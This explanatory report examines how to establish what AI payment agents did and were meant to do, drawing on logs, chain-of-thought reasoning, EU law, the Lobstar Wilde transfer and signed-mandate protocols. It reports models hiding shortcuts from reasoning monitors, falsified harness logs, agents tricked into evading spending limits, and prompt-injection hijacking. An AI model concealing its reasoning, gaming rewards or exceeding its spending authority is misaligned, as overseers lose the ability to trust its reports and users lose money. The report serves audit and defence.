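Zhao and colleagues invented the records in their case and have not tested whether auditors who use their method reach better verdicts. They also assume that the people under audit may leave actions out of their own records but never invent any. That assumption seems too generous for a company that has just lost $45,000, since an employee who forgot to phone the supplier might add a call to the log afterwards. The phone company's records would be better evidence of whether the call took place, though they wouldn't show what anyone said.

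### Why a signed log can still leave out a payment

Companies that sell AI agents often offer "tamper-proof" logs. One common way to make them is a hash chain. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and it changes if the data does. Each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so editing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. A digital signature shows whose key signed the log.

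These techniques protect entries already in the log, but they can't reveal one that was never written. Zhao and colleagues prove this with an argument that also applies to the payments. On one weekend, the agent might make 31 payments, all properly approved, and log them all. On another, it might make the same 31 payments and one more without approval, which it leaves out of the log. The two logs would be identical, with valid signatures, so an auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict for both weekends. "Supported" would be wrong for the second weekend and "contradicted" would be wrong for the first, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable".

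The bank's record would reveal a payment missing from the agent's log. If the log left out payment B, the balance calculated from it would be $1,764,000. The bank statement shows $1,719,000, which is lower by $45,000, the amount of payment B.

Dai and colleagues tested the same weakness on a real harness by adding a hash chain and making the harness write false records as it ran. It left out a reply from the AI model in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

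Records can also have gaps that nobody intended. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, accepts one action at a time. If the model's reply contains more than one, the harness rejects it, prompts the model for a single action, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found unrecorded rejections in 19 of 28 runs with one model. Only 33 of the 365 unaltered records they checked would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent, but a reader with only the records couldn't have told which ones were misleading.

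Reading records more carefully doesn't help much in spotting alterations. Dai and colleagues altered one detail in each of 115 records and asked AI models and people to identify the altered copies. One AI model caught 49% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered records. Another caught 85% but flagged 42% of the unaltered ones. Groups of three people, deciding by majority vote, caught 37%.

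Using software to compare two records worked far better. The researchers logged all the traffic between harness and model from outside the harness, and the software checked that log against the harness's own. In the test whose rules were all fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. Giving the AI readers the second log made little difference to how often they identified what had gone wrong. A company should therefore have a program compare the logs instead of giving a manager two long files.

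These experiments used programming tasks. Payments are easier in one respect, because a bank keeps an independent record of every transfer. But the bank has no record of the emails and invoices the agent read first, and in payment B the email matters as much as the transfer. The company could get that email from its mail provider. The AI model's provider may also have a copy of everything the harness sent it. In the experiments, one model provider's stored copies matched the outside log exactly. The company would need a contract that lets it see those copies, and would have to ask for them before the provider deletes them.

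### Is the agent's written reasoning evidence of why it paid?

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and a harness can save it. After payment B, the company might read in the saved reasoning that the email mentioned a real invoice and gave a plausible reason for changing banks. A deceived clerk would probably say much the same. But a model's written reasoning can leave out or misdescribe what determined its action.

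The agent's reasoning is still worth reading. In *CoT Monitoring*, an earlier OpenAI paper, researchers had one AI model read another's reasoning during programming tasks. This could catch cheating far more effectively than looking only at the second model's actions and output. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, also recommended reading models' reasoning, but warned that some misbehaviour would escape notice and that reading the reasoning might not remain possible.

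Researchers often test whether a model's stated reasoning reflects what caused its answer by planting a hint in the question, checking whether the hint changed the answer, and then seeing whether the reasoning mentions it. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a 2025 study found that reasoning models disclosed their reliance on the hint less than 20% of the time. Similarly, a line in the footer of a fraudster's email reading "details already verified" might change the agent's decision without appearing in its explanation.

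*Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes similar problems that occur without artificial, planted hints. A model may answer yes when asked whether X is greater than Y, and also when asked whether Y is greater than X, with reasoning that supports each answer. In another case, a model's knowledge about a real person overrode what the user had explicitly asked for, and its reasoning gave no sign of this.

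A longer explanation isn't necessarily better. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested models that were supposed to stay faithful to source documents. When a Claude Sonnet model reasoned about sources in one part of the tests, it called the source misinformation and then departed from it 65.1% of the time. GPT-4o's most common failure was to depart from the source without mentioning it. Claude's explanations looked responsible, and a reader would have needed the original instruction to see that the model had substituted a different task. More reassuringly, models that explicitly reasoned towards following the source almost always did so.

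Training can also make reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026, quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*) describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a high score without properly doing the task) also reached the model's written reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a similar run where the penalty couldn't reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

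The run wasn't part of any model Google released, so the percentages don't describe a product that a company might use to pay bills. But a reader who counted only the shortcuts the model admitted would have wrongly thought its behaviour was improving. A company that buys an agent usually can't tell whether the model's training included a penalty like this one.

Future records may also contain less of an agent's reasoning. In September 2026, safety researchers said that OpenAI's Astra model appeared to do less of its reasoning in visible text (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*).

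Written reasoning is most useful as a source of ideas to test. If the invoice number appears in the reasoning for payment B, an investigator can remove the number from a copy of the email and run the agent again with no access to real money. The agent's output may vary, so the investigator would need to run both versions many times. If the agent paid in 90 of 100 runs with the number and 88 of 100 without it, the number probably made little difference. The test shows how the agent tends to behave, which helps in fixing it, but can't prove what happened on that Saturday. It also works only if the company can still run the same version of the model with the same settings.

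The lender and the bank don't need to know why the agent paid. The model's written reasoning matters more to an auditor who wants to know whether a duplicate was a one-off, or to a customer trying to prove that the vendor's software was defective. The auditor or customer should check that reasoning against other records. In payment A, if the model wrote that it had found no earlier payment of the invoice, the agent log should show whether it searched for one.

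### Does the law require companies to keep these records?

*Article 12* of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires "high-risk" systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. The article lists specific records, such as the start and end time of each use, only for certain biometric systems. For other high-risk systems, it doesn't specify which records would settle a dispute or who should write them.

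The duty was due to apply from August 2026. In July, the EU postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the technical standards that companies would need in order to comply were late.

An agent that pays supplier invoices probably falls outside Article 12. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a system's classification depends on its intended use. Annex I covers safety components in products such as lifts and toys. Annex III lists uses such as employment decisions, credit scoring and insurance pricing, but not paying a company's bills. The closest entry, according to Leaseurope, covers systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud.

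The answer could change if the agent also decided which self-employed suppliers could have an advance, based on how likely each was to repay it. That looks much more like assessing a person's credit. Deciding who gets credit would be hard to describe as a narrow procedural task, so the company might struggle to rely on the exemption for such tasks, which William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* lists among the ways out of the high-risk category. The European Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026 also deal with agents, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*.

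If Article 12 did apply, a log could satisfy it and still miss the main cause of payment B. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors aren't enough for high-risk work shared by people and AI, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what. A log of everything the agent read that weekend wouldn't contain the staff manual, and only someone who already knew the rule about phoning suppliers would notice it was missing.

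Other laws fill part of the gap. The accounting rules for US listed companies cover records of the payments, but not necessarily records of the agent's steps or reasoning. A company in the US that expects a lawsuit must also preserve relevant evidence, and a court can penalise it if it doesn't. On Monday morning, the company in the example should therefore turn off any automatic deletion of the agent's logs and ask its vendor to do the same. It should also save the agent's instructions, settings and model version before anyone tries to fix the agent, because a fix could make it impossible to run the test again.

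## Why can it be harder to show what the agent was meant to do?

In February 2026 a stranger on the social network X asked an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde for 4 SOL, about $320 in cryptocurrency, to treat his uncle's tetanus. The agent sent him its entire holding of another cryptocurrency, about 52.4 million tokens. The transfer is on a public ledger, so anyone can check the amount, the time and the receiving account. But the ledger doesn't show whether the agent was meant to give money away.

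### What was Lobstar Wilde for?

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had set the agent up days earlier with $50,000. Strangers then created a cryptocurrency named after the agent and gave it 5% of the supply. Nearly all the tokens it sent came from that gift.

Reports differ on what those tokens were worth. ForkLog (2026) valued them at about $250,000, the figure in the agent's post about the mistake. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* put them at roughly $441,000 at the time of the transfer and almost $550,000 later. The recipient sold them within about fifteen minutes for around $40,000, because there weren't enough buyers for so many tokens at once.

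People also disagree about what went wrong. ForkLog reports one X user's theory that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens but made a decimal error, misreading a number from another program and sending a thousand times too many. The arithmetic fits, since a thousandth of the transfer would have been worth between $250 and $441.

In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash, writing as pashpashpash, blames the agent's loss of memory after a crash forced him to start a new session. The agent could read its old conversations, but it didn't work out from them that it already owned millions of tokens. It bought about $300 worth, checked its balance only afterwards, and treated all 52 million tokens as the new purchase. This seems the better explanation because it accounts for the agent sending everything, whereas a thousandfold error would have emptied the wallet only by coincidence.

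Some traders suspected a publicity stunt. The attention did push up the token's price, and fees from the extra trading helped raise the agent's wallet above $300,000 by the end of the weekend. But SolanaFloor reports no evidence that anyone planned the transfer. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation*, attributes the transfer to a misreading of the stranger's request.

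The first two theories assume that the agent meant to make a small gift. Whether its instructions allowed even a small gift depends on which account of them is right. According to ForkLog, Pash had told the agent to turn $50,000 into $1 million. Pash says he told it to be itself and have fun, and promised to provide whatever it wanted. A $300 gift to a stranger fits Pash's account, but looks like a waste of money under ForkLog's unless the gifts counted as marketing, since the agent's posts about them attracted trading, which generated fees.

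The agent had also made such gifts before. Pash knew about them, found them amusing, and told the agent after the crash that it could carry on as before. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explains in *Agentic AI Part II* that a user who repeatedly lets an agent do a kind of task may have implicitly authorised it. Such implied authority would probably cover a gift of a few hundred dollars, but not one more than a thousand times larger.

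### Purpose is in several places at once

Lobstar Wilde's character and long-term notes were stored in text files, including one called SOUL.md. The agent rewrote that file as it read books, so an investigator who opened it to find out what Pash wanted would be reading text written partly by the agent.

In the payments example, the company's wishes are spread more widely. The instruction about invoices and discounts is in the agent's prompt, and the $50,000 cap is in its settings. The rule about phoning suppliers is in a staff manual that nobody gave the agent, and the $2 million minimum is in a loan agreement. Staff may also have unwritten habits, such as asking the treasurer before paying a large batch early.

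The vendor also gives the agent instructions. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper on AI and agency law, points out that the firm that trained the model, the firm that hosts it, the developer who built the product and the user all influence what one agent does. It also notes that developers' instructions take priority over users' for safety and security. If the vendor had told its agent to capture as many discounts as possible, that instruction would help explain the thirty early payments, but the company might never have seen it. The instruction would also give the company a better claim against the vendor than anything in the company's own records.

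### Nobody can write everything down

Even together, these documents would leave questions open. Economists study the same problem in contracts, which can't cover every situation because writing one that did would cost too much. Kurz, Alidemi and Schmidt's *Accountable AI Delegation in Banking* (2026) draws on 1986 work by Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart about who gets to decide what a contract leaves open, a power they called residual control.

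A company normally keeps the right to decide how its own money is used. If a clerk's instructions don't cover a case, the clerk can ask. An agent can decide the same kind of case itself in seconds, so the company may still have the right to decide but learn about the decision only after the money has gone.

The legal scholar Kolt (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail website from an investment of $100,000, an instruction much like the one ForkLog attributes to Pash. The user doesn't say which site to use, what to sell or how to advertise. Some of this vagueness may be deliberate, because a principal may expect the agent to know more when it has to decide. A company that lets its agent choose which discounts to take is relying on the agent to have that knowledge.

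Asking the principal would fill many gaps, and Kolt discusses training agents to be uncertain about their principals' goals so that they ask more often. But every question takes up some of the time the agent was supposed to save. Goodwin describes the same trade-off in shopping. Showing the user each shop's terms before the agent buys, including whether the sale is final, would prevent disputes but make the product less attractive.

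### When an old permission outlives today's instruction

Sometimes the user's wishes are clear to only one of the companies involved. Aashis Luitel gives an example in Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026). A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway.

A user might ask an agent to search for shirts without buying any, then find a charge for shirts. The retailer has a record of an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the search. If the user had also asked the agent last month to replace worn-out work shirts, the charge might belong to that task.

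The purchase went through because the user had given the agent access to the account weeks earlier, using a token that the retailer's system accepts as proof of permission. The token still worked, and the retailer never saw the new instruction. The law firm FBT Gibbons points out in *The Authority Problem* that an authenticated transaction is not necessarily an authorised one.

Agency law covers a similar situation with human agents. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a principal can withdraw an agent's authority at any time, and the withdrawal takes effect once the agent has notice of it. The user's words would therefore end a human shopper's actual authority to buy the shirt, though the retailer might still rely on apparent authority. A dispute between the user and the provider would be easier to settle, because the provider has the instruction.

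Timing can make it harder to show what the agent was meant to do. If a manager withdraws an agent's permission at 2:00 and the bank confirms a payment at 2:01, the agent may have sent the order before or after the withdrawal. The bank's confirmation alone wouldn't show an investigator which came first. Software can also rely on a check that is no longer valid. Kurz and colleagues simulated 123 payment histories in which no payment should have gone out. A program that relied on its earlier check released a payment in 23 of them, while programs that checked again just before paying released none.

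### People remember their instructions differently after a loss

On Friday, the finance chief in the example might have been delighted to hear that the agent had found $12,000 of discounts. On Monday, with the loan in breach, the same person may say that nobody could have thought early payments mattered more than the loan. They may be sincere, because people who learn of a problem easily come to believe they had always expected it.

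A company may also have a financial reason to describe its old instructions as narrowly as possible. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that principals who want to escape liability typically argue either that there was no agency relationship or that the agent exceeded its authority. Narrower instructions make the second argument easier. Goodwin thinks consumers who regret a purchase can also plausibly claim that the agent exceeded its authority, because they rarely defined that authority precisely.

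Pash published his account of the "have fun" instruction after the transfer. What he posted before the loss is better evidence of what he wanted then, because he didn't yet know which version would suit him. He may well have given the agent both instructions.

An investigator can also look at how the principal reacted to earlier results. If the agent had taken large discounts every month and managers had praised it, those managers would struggle to argue that discounts needed special approval. The company would also weaken its case if it disowned the early payments but kept the $12,000.

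When a principal and an agent honestly disagree over unclear instructions, courts have long made the principal bear the loss if the agent's interpretation was reasonable (Supreme Court of Colorado, 1935). This gives principals a reason to write clearly. Applied to software, the rule would mostly help vendors, who could argue that their product's interpretation of a company's vague instructions was reasonable.

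### Who speaks for the company?

A company can't have intentions of its own, so somebody has to say what the agent was meant to do, and people at the company may honestly disagree. The finance chief may say the agent's job was to capture discounts, while the treasurer may say that keeping enough cash always came first. The accounts manager who typed the instruction may have had neither in mind.

The Restatement requires agents to follow lawful instructions from the principal and from people the principal has designated. A human clerk's reporting line usually makes clear who those people are, but companies don't always define a reporting line for software.

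Suppose the treasurer had emailed the accounts team on Friday, asking them to keep at least $2.5 million in the bank, and the agent could read that mailbox. If the agent had treated the email as an instruction, it would have stopped the early payments in time. But an agent that obeys emails about money is easy to deceive, as payment B showed. The company needs to tell the agent whose instructions to follow and give it a way to check who sent them.

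### Two payments with identical records

Kurz and colleagues constructed a case in which nobody can tell from the record of a payment whether the software did what the bank wanted. The payment is for 60 units of money, and the bank has to settle an open question before it can pay. A fast check takes two units of time and four units of staff effort. Asking for clarification takes six units of time but only one of effort. Both fit within the deadline of eight units of time.

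A bank that puts customers first would choose the fast check, because it involves less delay. A bank that puts its own costs first would ask for clarification. The researchers then describe two histories:

| | First history | Second history |
|---|---|---|
| What the bank had authorised | Put the bank's costs first | Put customers first |
| What the software received | Put the bank's costs first | Put the bank's costs first |
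| What the software chose | Clarification | Clarification |
| Favourable answer arrives | Time 6 | Time 6 |
| Bank renews its approval | Time 7 | Time 7 |
| Bank commits the payment | Time 10 | Time 10 |
| Did the software follow the rule it received? | Yes | Yes |
| Did it follow the bank's authorised priority? | Yes | No |

In the second history, someone or something changed the priority before it reached the software. The transaction record, which contains the amount, the time of payment and the decision to pay, is the same in both histories. A reviewer who also had the rule the software used could confirm that the software had followed it. To find the error, the reviewer would also need the priority the bank had authorised at the time and evidence of any approved change to it.

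The researchers also tested how often such an error would change what the software did. When they reversed the priority in 32 combinations of circumstances, the software chose a different route in only four. It followed the rule it had received in all 32.

The error was harmless in the other 28 combinations because there was no real choice to make. With a deadline of three units instead of eight, for example, only the fast check could finish in time, whichever priority the software had. A company could therefore test an agent on dozens of ordinary cases without discovering that the agent had the wrong priority. To find the error, the company would need to test cases where the two priorities lead to different choices.

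Leaving out a rule did more damage than reversing a priority. The researchers built 576 test cases by repeating the 32 combinations under different labels and later answers. Reversing the priority changed the route in 96 cases but broke none of the bank's fixed requirements. When the researchers left out the deadline, the software missed it in 120 cases. When they left out the rule that the bank could proceed directly only on verified facts, the software broke that rule in 192. Payment B resembles the last test, because the company had a rule about checking bank details but never passed it on.

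These tests used simple programs that always follow their rules, so the percentages don't predict how often an AI agent would go wrong. An AI agent could also misread a correct instruction. The researchers also assume that the bank had decided on its priority and that someone can find out what it was. In the second history, one saved document would resolve the dispute. In the payments example, the company may never have decided how to weigh discounts against cash, so there may be no such document.

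### What would a reasonable agent have believed?

Under US agency law, a human agent can have actual authority to do something their instructions don't cover. They have it if, when they act, they reasonably believe from what the principal has said and done that the principal wants them to do it. An agent who knows what the principal means by a phrase should use that meaning. Otherwise, they should read it as a reasonable person in their position would, given the context and the circumstances they had notice of.

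In an example from Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), Paul hires Adam to buy some first-edition gaming books, without knowing that the seller is someone who bullied him at school. The seller adds a clause to the contract that would require Paul to take any claim about the bullying to private arbitration. Adam has authority to sign an ordinary contract for the books but not this one. Paul never mentioned such clauses, but no reasonable person would think he wanted to give up his right to a trial to buy books.

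The same test works quite well for a human clerk who made the early payments. A clerk who had read the loan agreement couldn't reasonably have believed that the company wanted to breach it for $12,000. Even a clerk who had never heard of the loan should probably have asked someone before spending almost 40% of the company's cash in one weekend.

The test is harder to apply to software. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that a human agent agrees to act under the principal's control, which software does not do. Courts also have no reliable way to find out what an AI agent believed. According to Kolt, how to uncover what such a system "knows" is an open scientific question, and a model's written reasoning may misdescribe what led to its action.

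A court could ignore belief and ask only what a reasonable person would have understood. Kolt cites Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who argue that the law can use objective standards to impose liability for AI systems that have no intentions. But the court would still have to decide what information to assume a reasonable person in the agent's position had. A clerk would normally have the staff manual and know to phone about new bank details. A person who had only the agent's files might not know to phone, though they might still be suspicious of the email.

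It is also unclear what an agent has notice of. Suppose the loan agreement was in a shared folder with 20,000 other documents, and the agent could open them all. Nobody would expect a new clerk to have read the whole folder. A court might expect more of software, which could search the folder in seconds, but the agent would have had to identify loan terms as relevant to paying suppliers. The company could hardly complain that the agent missed the document if its managers hadn't thought to point it out.

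If the law treats the software as a tool, what the company wanted won't decide whether it is bound to its suppliers. In *Quoine v B2C2*, for example, the majority asked what the programmer knew. What the company wanted still matters to its auditor, who has to decide whether management authorised the payments, and it matters in a dispute with the vendor over whether the agent worked properly.

### Is the purpose harder to show for payments A, B and C?

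For payment A, it is easy to show what the agent was meant to do, because nobody needs a document to know that the company wanted to pay each invoice once. What happened may be less obvious. Suppose the agent first paid the invoice on Friday, received no confirmation, and tried again on Saturday. Kurz and colleagues recommend that a bank unsure whether a payment went through should keep the money reserved and check what happened before trying again. An investigator would have to find out whether the agent had overlooked the first payment or had known about it and assumed that it had failed, because each error would need a different fix.

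The purpose of payment B is also clear, since the company wanted to pay its supplier and not a thief. But it never told the agent how much checking it expected. Most of the work would go into finding out who sent the email, what the agent read and where the money went.

For Payment C, by contrast, the bank statement shows thirty payments of $39,600, and nobody disputes the amounts or the recipients. The dispute is over the manager's instruction, which was something like "take discounts where they save you money". Read literally, the instruction covers all thirty payments, because each one saved $400. If it means discounts that leave the company better off overall, it doesn't cover payments that put a $5 million loan at risk.

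Under the second reading, someone has to decide where the agent should have stopped. If payments A and B went out first, the company couldn't afford the last eight early payments. Those eight saved only $3,200 in total, so it's hard to believe anyone wanted them. Without payments A and B, the company could have afforded three of the eight. Whether the agent should have made the twenty-third early payment would then depend partly on whether it had already paid a fraudster.

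The narrower reading seems to be what the company would have wanted if someone had asked on Friday, but that doesn't prove the company had told the agent so. The best evidence would be from before the weekend, such as the treasurer's cash plan for the month, emails about why the company bought the agent, or records of how clerks used to handle discounts. If clerks had always asked the treasurer before paying a large batch early, that would support the narrower reading, but if they had taken every discount on offer, that would support the wider one.

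### When the acts are harder to establish

The more a principal leaves for the agent to decide, the harder it is to show what the agent was meant to do. A company that tells its agent to pay one $500 electricity bill each month leaves very little room for argument about that. If the money goes elsewhere, the dispute will be over how that happened.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to change $10,000 into Canadian dollars by the end of the day. The agent loses the money on a bet with borrowed funds, which no sensible reading of the instruction covers. The user would need to know whether the agent misread a setting, another program passed on the wrong order, or someone else had gained access to the account.

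Spending limits are also clear statements of what a user wants. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale found that most of the leading AI models they tested could get around such limits. A user whose agent did this could easily show what the limit was, but might need the agent's logs to show how it was exceeded. If those logs were missing, or if an employee could have used the agent's login, the user might never learn who or what removed the limit.

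Lobstar Wilde's transfer raises both problems. Even if everyone agreed that Pash had allowed small gifts, the public ledger would look the same after a decimal error as after a memory failure. To tell them apart, an investigator would need the agent's record of when it checked its balance, what number it got and how many tokens it then decided to send.

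## Do signed mandates settle the question?

Nik Pash could have avoided the argument over Lobstar Wilde's instructions by signing a copy of them before he gave the agent any money. Several payment companies are now building systems for signed mandates, which set out some or all of what a principal has authorised in a form that software can read. If anyone changes the text, the digital signature no longer matches. Software can check each payment against the mandate before it goes through, which would prevent many disputes over limits. A mandate helps much less with payment C, where the argument is about what the company wanted from its discounts.

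### How the Agent Payments Protocol works

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* explains that the company later gave AP2 to that industry association, which writes open standards, to keep the protocol independent of any one platform. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* covers version 0.2, which is mainly for shopping, and lists real-time bank transfers as a later addition.

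The protocol uses two kinds of mandate. The merchant receives a checkout mandate, which covers what the agent may buy. The firms that handle the payment receive a payment mandate, which covers how much the agent may pay and from which card or account.

Suppose a user wants a pair of limited-edition gold trainers for no more than $200, and won't be online when they go on sale. The purchase would work like this:

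1. The agent turns the request into two "open" mandates, which contain limits instead of a finished order.
2. A screen that doesn't use AI shows the mandates to the user, who approves them, for example with a fingerprint. Software then signs them. The mandates name the agent's own cryptographic key, so another program can't use them, and they should expire as soon as the task allows. The ones in AP2's example last an hour.
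3. The user leaves. When the trainers go on sale at $199, the merchant sends the agent a signed description of the order.
4. The agent signs two "closed" mandates for that order, each containing a hash of it.
5. The firm that holds the user's card details, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment mandates and issues a payment token.
6. The merchant checks the order against the checkout mandates. Its payment firm checks that the token matches the order. Both send back signed receipts.

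If the user is still online when the agent has filled the basket, the user signs the closed mandates directly.

Each firm sees only the limits it needs to check. A shop doesn't learn which other shops the user would have accepted. It usually doesn't learn the maximum price either, because that limit is in the payment mandate.

Ordinary software has to make all these checks because AP2 treats the agent itself as a possible attacker. The protocol assumes that nobody can reliably stop attackers from hijacking an agent with hidden instructions. A hijacked agent might still buy the wrong trainers, but the checks should stop it from spending $2,000 on them.

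AP2 would probably have prevented the unwanted shirt purchase. A merchant that follows the protocol needs a checkout mandate before it completes an order, and a user who had told the agent not to buy wouldn't have signed one. An open mandate signed last month to buy work shirts could still allow the purchase, which is a good reason for short expiry dates.

In a dispute, the merchant or the agent can supply the checkout mandate and receipt, and the payment firms can supply the others. An investigator recalculates the hashes to confirm that all the documents belong to the same order. The documents are then evidence of what the user and each firm saw. But AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* doesn't specify how long firms must keep them, how an investigator obtains them, or how to resolve the dispute. Contracts and card network rules still determine who bears the loss.

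### Mastercard's Verifiable Intent and Mandato

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)*, a draft specification (version 0.1), links several signed records to show that an agent stayed within what a person had allowed. According to a summary on the website Legal Context Protocol, the card issuer signs a record that ties the consumer's identity to a card and lasts about a year. The consumer signs another that sets limits, such as a maximum amount.

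Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, complements AP2 more than it competes with it. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says that AP2 standardises how users define and communicate their consent, while Verifiable Intent standardises how others verify the evidence of that consent. Both let a merchant ask for more confirmation when the consumer is away. Verifiable Intent is meant to give merchants enough information to decide whether they need that confirmation, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google*.

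The FIDO Alliance is using both as a starting point for its own standards, in a working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa. EMVCo, the technical body behind the EMV card standards, has also asked for comments on a draft framework for payments by agents. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that the framework would let merchants, card issuers and networks see what the consumer authorised, information they don't routinely share today.

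Companies need something broader, because their agents do more than shop. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes a program that sits between an agent and all its tools. The tools accept requests only from this program, so the agent can't bypass it. The company signs a mandate that states which tools the agent may use, with what amounts or recipients, until when, and whether a person must confirm first. The program refuses anything the mandate doesn't allow, and no AI model takes part in that decision.

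The program records each decision, including refusals, in a hash-chained log, and an outside service regularly timestamps the log. If a manager later approves an action the program refused, the program adds the approval to the log without erasing the refusal. Racioppi is still building the system and has published a plan for testing it but no results.

### What does the signature prove?

A valid signature proves whose key signed the mandate and that nobody has changed the text since. It can also help prove when the mandate was signed, though the time is only as reliable as the clock that supplied it.

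The key that signs a mandate may not belong to the user, because AP2 lets the company that provides the agent sign on the user's behalf once the user has approved the mandate on that company's screen. If the user later denied approving it, the provider would be relying on its own signature. AP2 also allows a separate firm, such as a bank, to issue the user a credential for signing. A signature made with that credential would be better evidence in a dispute with the provider.

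The signature also doesn't show that the agent translated the request correctly. In AP2, the agent writes the text of the mandate after working out what the user wants, and the specification doesn't cover how it should do that. In one of the documentation's examples, a user wants two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. The price is easy to turn into a limit, but AP2 has no standard limit for being near a stage, so the agent would have to list acceptable tickets. If the list included row 40, the user might approve it without checking a seating plan. The signature would then be good evidence that the user agreed to row 40, even though they had asked for seats near the stage.

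Two programs could read the same signed payment limit differently. AP2 defines the maximum for a single payment as a whole number of cents, but the example beside the definition gives a maximum of 100.50, which makes sense only in dollars. If one program wrote a $500 limit as 50,000 cents and another read that number as dollars, the second would apply a limit of $50,000, and the signature would still be valid.

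AP2 tries to catch bad translations by making the agent repeat the task back to the user. A merchant can also insist on confirmation if the request isn't for a specific product. In Fortune, Luitel suggests that the provider should keep the user's original words as well as the limits it made from them, so that an investigator could compare the two. Even a company that trusts its vendor would benefit from this, since the manager who typed the instruction may not remember the exact wording.

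A signed mandate can match the user's instructions exactly and still leave out something important. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (Acharya, 2025) describes a blockchain version of signed mandates, in which a program controls the money and releases it only for payments within the user's limits. Acharya concedes that an agent could still do undesirable things within those limits, and relies on careful drafting to reduce the risk. Racioppi similarly writes that mandates constrain an agent's authority, "not judgment".

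Signing can also hurt the signer. If the company in the example had signed an instruction to take discounts "where they save money", the vendor could produce it as proof that the company had authorised payment C. The company would then find it harder to argue that it had meant something narrower.

### Recording what the user saw

Kurz and colleagues mention a September 2026 proposal by Louck, Dvir and Stulman to bind an agent's spending authority to evidence of what the software showed the customer. AP2 already requires a screen without AI to display the mandate, but users also rely on what the agent told them earlier. For example, an agent might say a fare is refundable, and the user might then approve a mandate that lists only the flight and price. If the fare turned out not to be refundable, the mandate would support the airline, but a record of the agent's statement would support the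 user's complaint against the provider.

The same kind of record would help with payment C. If the finance chief had approved the thirty early payments on a screen that read "30 discounts, saving $12,000", the approval would be weak evidence that the company had accepted a breach of its loan. If the screen had also shown that $1,719,000 would be left in the account, the finance chief would have much more to explain, even though the signed list of invoices could be identical.

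A record of the screen doesn't prove that anyone understood it, as Citibank found with its three approvers.

### Why authority needs a second check

A mandate can be genuine but out of date. This is why, in the simulation by Kurz and colleagues, a program that relied on an earlier check released payments in 23 of the 123 histories that should have been blocked. In the basic setup, the program assessed a payment at time 0 and committed it at time 10. In many histories something changed in between, such as the bank withdrawing the agent's permission or the evidence supporting the payment expiring.

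Relying on an old check can also stop a good payment. The same program blocked the payment in one of the 21 histories where it should have gone ahead.

Several payments can also exceed a limit together even if each is within it. In another test, Kurz and colleagues used two payments of 40 units each and a cap of 70. Either payment fits under the cap, but together they total 80. The program therefore has to check the limit and deduct the payment from it in a single step, so that no other payment can use the same allowance in between.

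The company in the example could easily have had this problem even with a minimum-cash rule. After payments A and B, it had $2,907,000. Any one of the early payments alone would have left $2,867,400, well above the $2 million minimum. A program that checked each of the thirty against the $2,907,000 balance would have approved them all, and the account would still have fallen to $1,719,000.

AP2 deals with part of this by requiring whoever checks a total budget to track what the agent has already spent, but a firm that sees only some of the agent's payments can't do that. Withdrawing a mandate creates a similar difficulty, because the withdrawal has no effect until notice of it reaches the program that checks payments. Mandato refuses all requests if its information about withdrawals is too old. That is safe, but a lost connection could stop a company from paying anyone.

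### A signed mandate for the company in the example

Suppose the finance chief had signed this mandate on the Monday before the bad weekend:

- **Payments:** approved supplier invoices only, up to $50,000 each.
- **Total:** no more than $500,000 from Monday to Sunday.
- **Cash:** no payment that would leave less than $2,000,000 in the account, based on the bank's balance immediately before the payment.
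- **Bank details:** only accounts that an employee has confirmed by phone and entered in the supplier register.
- **Discounts:** pay early where it saves money.
- **Expiry:** midnight on Sunday, or earlier if the finance chief withdraws the mandate.

If the agent made no other payments that week and tried to make the same 32 in the same order, the results would be:

| Payment | What happens | Cash left |
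|---|---|---|
| A: duplicate | Goes out | $2,952,000 |
| B: fraudster | Stopped, because no employee confirmed the account | $2,952,000 |
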